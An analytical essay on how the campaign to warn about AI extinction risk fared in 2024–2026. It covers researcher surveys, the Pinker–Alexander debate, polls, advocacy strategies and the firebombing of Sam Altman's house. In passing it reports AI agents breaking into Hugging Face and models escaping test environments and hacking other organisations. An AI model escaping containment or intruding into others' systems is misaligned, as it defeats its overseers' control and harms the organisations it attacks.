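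Surveys avoid the problem of choosing whom to quote. Smith cites one, published in 2024, in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the average was higher, between 15% and 20%, because a minority gave very high figures. Most of the respondents are not rationalists, so the survey is good evidence that the worry has spread well beyond LessWrong. Grace's group, AI Impacts, once worked out of MIRI, but that link concerns the people who wrote the questions more than those who answered them. Researchers who were already worried may also have been more likely to reply.

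The thousands of researchers who answered the survey did not form their views independently, since they have read many of the same papers and used the same models. If each warning were independent and doubled the odds, ten would raise a 10% probability to more than 99%, and nobody thinks ten worried researchers should have that effect. A listener who starts at 10% learns from the median answer that the typical researcher is no more worried than they are. The survey does far more to persuade someone who thought the idea was a Berkeley eccentricity and had put the risk at one in a million.

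### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has written a book in praise of rationality and in 2020 was among the first to sign the petition to protect Scott Alexander's name. In September 2026 Alexander, frustrated with Pinker's posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and replied with an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*.

According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter, Pinker thinks people have exaggerated the risk of extinction. He argues that stories like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering with independent oversight,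 legal liability and human control. Alexander, by contrast, puts the chance of extinction at 20% and wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

Pinker's point about dominance doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, whose imagined machine uses up the world as a side effect of pursuing its goal, not from any desire to dominate. Pinker's argument about intelligence is harder to dismiss. He says doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine, whereas any real intelligence is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

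In his reply, Alexander says his case needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the same process continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He cites research which found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, so a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most others. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper which argued that no machine could be larger than a human because every object is big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person.

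He then reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two, but the next generation solved them. In 2023 Pinker doubted that progress would be exponential.

Alexander seems clearly right that AI will probably go on improving, but this doesn't settle what a more intelligent machine would do or whether people could control it. Pinker's remark about experiments still has some force, since a brilliant machine that had to wait for laboratory results might take over the world more slowly than Yudkowsky fears, if at all.

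The two men in this exchange admire the same habits of thought, and neither can plausibly accuse the other of being against reason. Yet they disagree about AI, so being rational in this general sense evidently doesn't commit anyone to the rationalists' conclusion. Pinker did make one remark about the community, that many of the people driving the race to release AI came from the circles that had warned about it, but his main arguments don't depend on it.

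Alexander was less polite. He joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and he called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Readers who already thought rationalists were arrogant probably did not change their minds. Pinker wrote about the subject again on 23 November. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, which gives people a way to support AI safety without being taken for believers in AI doom.

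### What the public thinks

Polls that circulated after Coxon's resignation suggest that many Americans are worried about AI. Mowshowitz quotes figures from David Shor, a Democratic pollster, showing that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, and 80% thought AI likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollster reminded them of competition with China. Another national poll reportedly found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

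A person can agree that AI is "likely" to be something that "could" threaten humanity while thinking extinction very improbable, so the 64% does not show how many people expect extinction. People also agree with many survey statements about things they rarely think about. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, but it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Mowshowitz, who would like the public to be alarmed, doubted that the full shift in opinion would remain after adjusting for how much people care.

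The questions were about AI, so the answers don't show what voters think of the people warning them. Someone who has never heard of the rationalists can't discount a warning because of its association with them. The people known to have done so, such as Marshall and roon, follow the subject closely. The association may therefore hurt the warnings' credibility most among journalists, officials and AI researchers, who are few but influential.

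To measure how much the association damages a warning's credibility, a researcher would have to vary the messenger and keep the message the same. The researcher could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would read a warning from "an AI researcher", the second would read the same warning from "an AI researcher who belongs to the rationalist community", and the third would read the second version with a short description of that community. The difference in belief between the first two groups would show the effect of the name, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of knowing what it refers to. If about half of the first group believed the warning, the researcher would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

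Varying the forecast would also be useful, with some people reading that the risk is 10% and others that it is 70%. The anonymous Democrat in Congress objected to extreme predictions, and that objection could easily look like hostility to rationalists because rationalists make so many of them. If just as many readers rejected the 70% forecast when it came from someone described only as an "AI researcher", changing the messenger wouldn't help.

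## How advocates have dealt with the reputation

Advocates have had to act without knowing whether rationalists or their forecast puts people off. Some have asked more eminent people to give the warning for them. Some have avoided the rationalist name, while MIRI began to state its worst fears to the general public. Others have tried to recruit such a wide range of people that rationalists become a small part of the movement. These strategies overlap a good deal, and MIRI has used at least three of them.

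### Borrowing authority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter.

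The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, so Yudkowsky and the head of OpenAI could both sign it, and someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. The Center also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A professor who privately feared extinction might have worried about looking foolish for saying so. The list of signatories showed her how many colleagues agreed, and she knew that they could see it too.

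Hinton and Bengio were listed first among the statement's signatories, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the law professor Laurence Tribe appeared further down. The range of signatories made it hard to dismiss them all as bloggers from Berkeley. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully.

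Advocates still use the list of signatories to the 2023 statement. The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* opens with it and introduces them as signatories. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, Representative Greg Casar argued in September 2026 that the United States needs a federal agency for AI because Altman and Amodei had signed statements that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons. His description is somewhat stronger than the 2023 statement, which only asks governments to give the two dangers similar priority.

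The drawback is that some of the most famous signatories sell AI. Critics in 2023 suspected them of advertising how powerful their products were, or of hoping to shape the rules in their own favour. The suspicion returned when AI executives called for a slowdown in 2026. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money. Hinton had left Google by the time he signed, so this objection hardly applies to him, but critics can still judge a list of professors and executives by the executives on it.

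Signing also commits people to very little. Representative Ted Lieu signed in 2023, the year he said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. According to a press report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta then got key lawmakers to tone down their more worried remarks. Lieu introduced his kill-switch bill in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

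### Avoiding the label

After Good Ventures stopped funding rationalist projects, effective altruists argued in 2024 about how far they should also distance themselves from the rationalists. A writer on their forum distinguished "capital R" Rationality, the Berkeley community with its jargon and customs, from "small r" rationality, the ordinary use of reason and evidence. The writer understood why people might want to leave the community but feared that they would accidentally abandon the use of reason and evidence too. A conference organiser might turn down a talk on prediction markets because it sounded rationalist, or a funder might reject a website that taught reasoning because the distinction was too much trouble to explain. Effective altruists who broke with the rationalists would have to do more of this teaching themselves.

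One commenter wanted to replace LessWrong's ideas with scientific scepticism, the tradition of James Randi and other debunkers of the paranormal. The writer replied that anyone looking there for a good introduction would find the New York City Skeptics' podcast, run by Julia Galef, who also co-founded CFAR. Another commenter asked whether rationalists should distance themselves from effective altruism, given its support for Sam Bankman-Fried. A clean separation would be hard because William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, has named LessWrong as one of the three groups that joined to form it.

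Advocacy groups can more easily leave out the word "rationalist". PauseAI, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety are all named for their aims. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, also didn't mention rationalists when he introduced the institute at a Senate forum in November 2023. In his *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), he called MIRI a research non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. This description was accurate, and the senators had little need to know about LessWrong.

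The same silence can look like concealment when a critic supplies the missing facts. In 2024 Edouard Harris, who had co-written a report on AI funded by the State Department, insisted that he wasn't an effective altruist. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* countered that he had been on LessWrong for years and had worked with MIRI, and concluded that he at least shared many of the movement's views. The article wrongly called LessWrong an effective altruist forum, so Harris's denial may have been true. But it didn't help him much, because readers learned about his links to MIRI from someone who thought them sinister.

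The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* takes this kind of argument much further. The student newspaper, which is hostile to the movement, alleges a "premeditated effort" to exploit the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits did help with the letter, and the newspaper links them to effective altruism through money and past jobs. It also cites one organiser's EA Forum account as evidence. Like Goertzel's evidence about Coxon, these links show sympathies and shared donors but not a secret plan.

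Advocates who leave out the word "rationalist" can also still be attacked under other labels. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting "doom". Critics of the administration called this a distraction from the public's growing concern. A day later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

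Some ties have practical consequences even if a group changes its name. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) describes draft rules under which the government would license outside organisations to evaluate AI systems. The conditions he has heard of include being a for-profit company, waiting before hiring people who have left AI companies, and refusing money from funders affiliated with those companies. He thinks such rules could exclude METR and Apollo, two of the best-known evaluators. He heard about the drafts in conversation, and they may change. But a group that declares its ties before a reporter finds them can argue about whether they matter without also having to explain why it kept quiet.

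### MIRI's blunt warning

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication in 2023. Its leaders had come to believe that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction. They wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until researchers understood such systems much better. On that view, another decade of technical papers would probably come too late, and a mild public warning would misrepresent their beliefs.

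Yudkowsky and Soares put the belief in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's reviewer, in *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, observed that they cared more about saving the world than about understating their case. The reviewer credited them with mostly leaving out the community's stranger ideas, but thought they hadn't entirely disowned its "quasi-mystical" side. The reviewer also thought some of the parables that open each chapter read like gibberish, including one about alien birds who argue over the right number of stones in a nest.

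Critics disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. The *New Yorker* listed it among the best books of the year, and David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". *Publishers Weekly* thought the book deserved a serious answer but presented very few opposing views. A reviewer for The Argument, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agreed with about half of the book but complained that Yudkowsky and Soares proved a fair bit less than they claimed, because their case needed two implicit premises besides the three they argue for at length.

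Yudkowsky and Soares used other people's authority to support even this book, collecting endorsements on its website. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended it as an account of the risks that advanced AI "could pose". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, went further and found it a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. A reader who sees only the two names could easily miss this difference.

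There is better evidence that the book reached a few lawmakers than that it had a wider influence, since good reviews and famous admirers don't show how many people bought it or changed their minds. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing and recommended it, saying "the title tells it all". Mowshowitz credits the book with convincing Casar, but he is a supporter describing someone else's change of mind. In public Casar tends to give other reasons. Besides the executives' signatures, he cited a poll in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). In that poll, by the progressive think tank Data for Progress, about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. The book may still have persuaded him, since politicians often give the public different arguments from the ones that convinced them.

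Soares found it much easier to get meetings with lawmakers. He told *New York* magazine's *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle for their attention, but that when he planned to meet one representative in September 2026, others kept stopping in. About six members of Congress came, asking how much time was left and what they should do. MIRI's bluntness evidently hadn't made Soares unwelcome, though he had been blunt for years without attracting this much interest.

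Honesty is a good reason for speaking this way. If someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely says only that AI "raises serious concerns", the statement is true, but listeners will infer a much lower figure. When they learn the real one, they may reasonably wonder what else the speaker has softened. Advocates who put the risk at 10% would mislead people in the opposite direction if they copied Yudkowsky's tone. If all advocates spoke honestly, the movement would therefore sound divided, which is less convenient for a campaign than a shared message, whether alarmed or moderate.

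### Private meetings and public pressure

For years most AI-safety advocates tried to persuade researchers, executives and officials in private. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that they saw little use in teaching the public about general AI because the public didn't write policy. They also feared that publicity would start a race to build it. The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. To gain direct access to policymakers, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, whose programme placed people in congressional offices and think tanks that work on AI policy.

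This approach depends on officials' goodwill, and companies can buy access too. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, has reported raising more than $75 million. The secrecy also caused distrust. A former Biden official told *Politico* that Silicon Valley considers effective altruists slightly to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

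However, private meetings can lead to public commitments. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes a year of lobbying Canada's parliament for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Samuel, who posts as Ishual, gave more than 200 briefings and spoke to over 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of parliament, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement. If he briefed all of these supporters, they make up about 30% of the lawmakers he met.

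These are Samuel's own figures, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. He had also worked in Bengio's research group, which gave him some scientific standing. But he reports public signatures that anyone can check, which are much better evidence than a claim of influence behind the scenes.

### Bringing in other people

PauseAI, an international campaign to pause the development of the most powerful AI, makes its case through street protests. In March 2026 the founder of its American branch, Holly Elmore, spoke at a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race. According to Transformer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white. One of their signs demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the OpenAI board's reason for firing Altman in 2023. Their main demand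 was that each company promise to pause if all the others did, a sensible condition for a company afraid of its rivals.

Some activists wanted to go further than PauseAI allows. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over civil disobedience, which the group forbids. Reichstadter helped to found another organisation, Stop AI, and in September 2025 he began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Several news sites covered the strike, but Anthropic didn't respond.

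Some people who fear AI do not want a mass movement. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of percents. Yet he told Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, that the people campaigning for a pause were "definitely bad". He objected less strongly to a pause itself. Shapira thinks the public needs to become more frightened, and quickly.

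In July 2026, nearly 60 video creators moved into Lighthaven for a month-long camp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* traces the idea to Aella, a writer and sex worker well known among rationalists, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven. Residents paid no rent but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight each day or leave.

Many of these videos didn't have to mention AI. Fernandez said that people would create an "indoctrination camp" by accident unless they tried very hard not to, so the organisers told people they were free to be silly. They hoped some of the creators would build loyal audiences and speak up about AI later, when it mattered, so the camp's success could be judged only years afterwards, if at all. One participant, a 19-year-old law student from Chile, had nearly 100,000 followers, but a follower count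 doesn't show how many people watched a video about AI or believed it.

One of the camp's mentors, the video essayist CJ the X, had told people at a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys". CJ thought that advocates were too close to Silicon Valley, and that listeners distrusted people who warned about AI but used it more than anyone else. Holding the camp at Lighthaven also exposed it to the community's reputation. Transformer's reporter went back one evening and found a "torture potluck" where volunteers queued to try waterboarding, and described it in an article about making AI safety more normal. Nobody was hurt, and Fernandez said the organisers hadn't known about the potluck.

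The Future of Life Institute has looked for allies further afield. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it had funded 30 projects to make videos and other material about AI safety, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Many of its new allies don't share the most extreme fears about AI. In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 political and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays a report in *The Verge*, adds that the organisers deliberately left out the AI industry. Industry executives had attended the institute's best-known conference in 2017. Steve Bannon, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the head of a teachers' union signed the resulting declaration.

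Republican organisers are doing similar work. In Shapira's *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement, and his wife Randan describe recruiting conservatives, parents and religious leaders. Shapira doubted that modest bills and protests against data centres would bring results in time. The Steinhausers answered that a coalition strong enough to regulate superintelligence would form through such efforts.

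The risk is that allies agree on a slogan but want different laws. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Senator Marsha Blackburn among the scheduled speakers at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026. She has also drafted a bill that ethanelasky considers hostile to AI safety because it would override state laws. A coalition can survive such a disagreement, but safety advocates will have less control over what it asks for. Some of them have long worried that jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks would push extinction off the agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that people feel these issues now, and that caring about them doesn't stop anyone from believing in a machine takeover.

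### The attack on Sam Altman's house

A movement that is open to anyone can't choose its members. On 10 April 2026, between 3 and 4 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack containing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI.

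His best-documented link to an advocacy group is the 34 messages he reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist". The name comes from a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The messages, one or two a month on a server open to anyone, show that he knew of PauseAI and took some part in its discussions, but not that the group directed him or knew what he was planning. Police also arrested two people for shooting at the house within the next two days, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to him.

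PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People who work on AI were also generally quick to condemn the attack, while many Reddit and Instagram users celebrated it. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of spreading fear before building a movement that could turn that fear into political action. The suspect's case doesn't fit that explanation very well because, if the reports are right, he had already found a group that offered him peaceful things to do.

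Groups that warn of extinction can report threats and forbid violence, and PauseAI has a stricter rule that bans direct action. But they can't guarantee that nobody who believes them will act alone, and softening the forecast to reduce that risk would raise the problem of honesty again.

### Why success is hard to credit

Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, reported that by November 2026, 42 senators due to sit in the next Congress and 120 members of the House had made statements that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. He had the AI model Claude grade the statements, then checked nearly all the senators himself and the House less thoroughly. Making such statements is easier than voting for a law, but this many would have been hard to imagine when Karnofsky was reviewing the Singularity Institute.

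Advocates can claim some of the credit for politicians' growing concern about AI risk, but AI itself changed at the same time. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes Trump officials' change of heart to a new AI model, about a year after Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety". When Rep. Greg Casar called for hearings with AI executives, the letter his office published cited models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. After Coxon resigned, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time.

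*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, records that lawmakers were already voicing fears of destruction at a roundtable on 16 April, so the summer's incidents didn't create all of the concern. It is less clear what moved Casar and Sanders. They were promoting their ban on superintelligence in mid-September, a year after MIRI's book came out and two months after the Hugging Face attack, so the timing doesn't show how much either influenced them. Nathalie Maréchal, a critic of Sanders, said on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that she had asked around Washington about what had convinced him, and nobody seemed to know.

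A comparison group would help show how much advocacy changed lawmakers' positions. Suppose that 50 out of 100 lawmakers who had met Soares or read the book called for strict rules that autumn, and so did 40 out of 100 similar lawmakers who had done neither. MIRI's advocacy would then account for at most 10 of the 50. ControlAI could produce better evidence by listing lawmakers, choosing at random whom to approach first, and comparing the two groups before approaching the rest.

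Even a good comparison might not separate the effects of the book from those of the incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the book prepared Casar and others to react when the incidents came. If he is right, lawmakers who had read the book might have done nothing without an incident, and those who hadn't read it might have treated the incident as an ordinary security failure. Amram seems to expect the book and further incidents to keep having a combined effect. He thinks Congress could act in 2027, and would be much more likely to after "warning shots or another Coxon-level media event".
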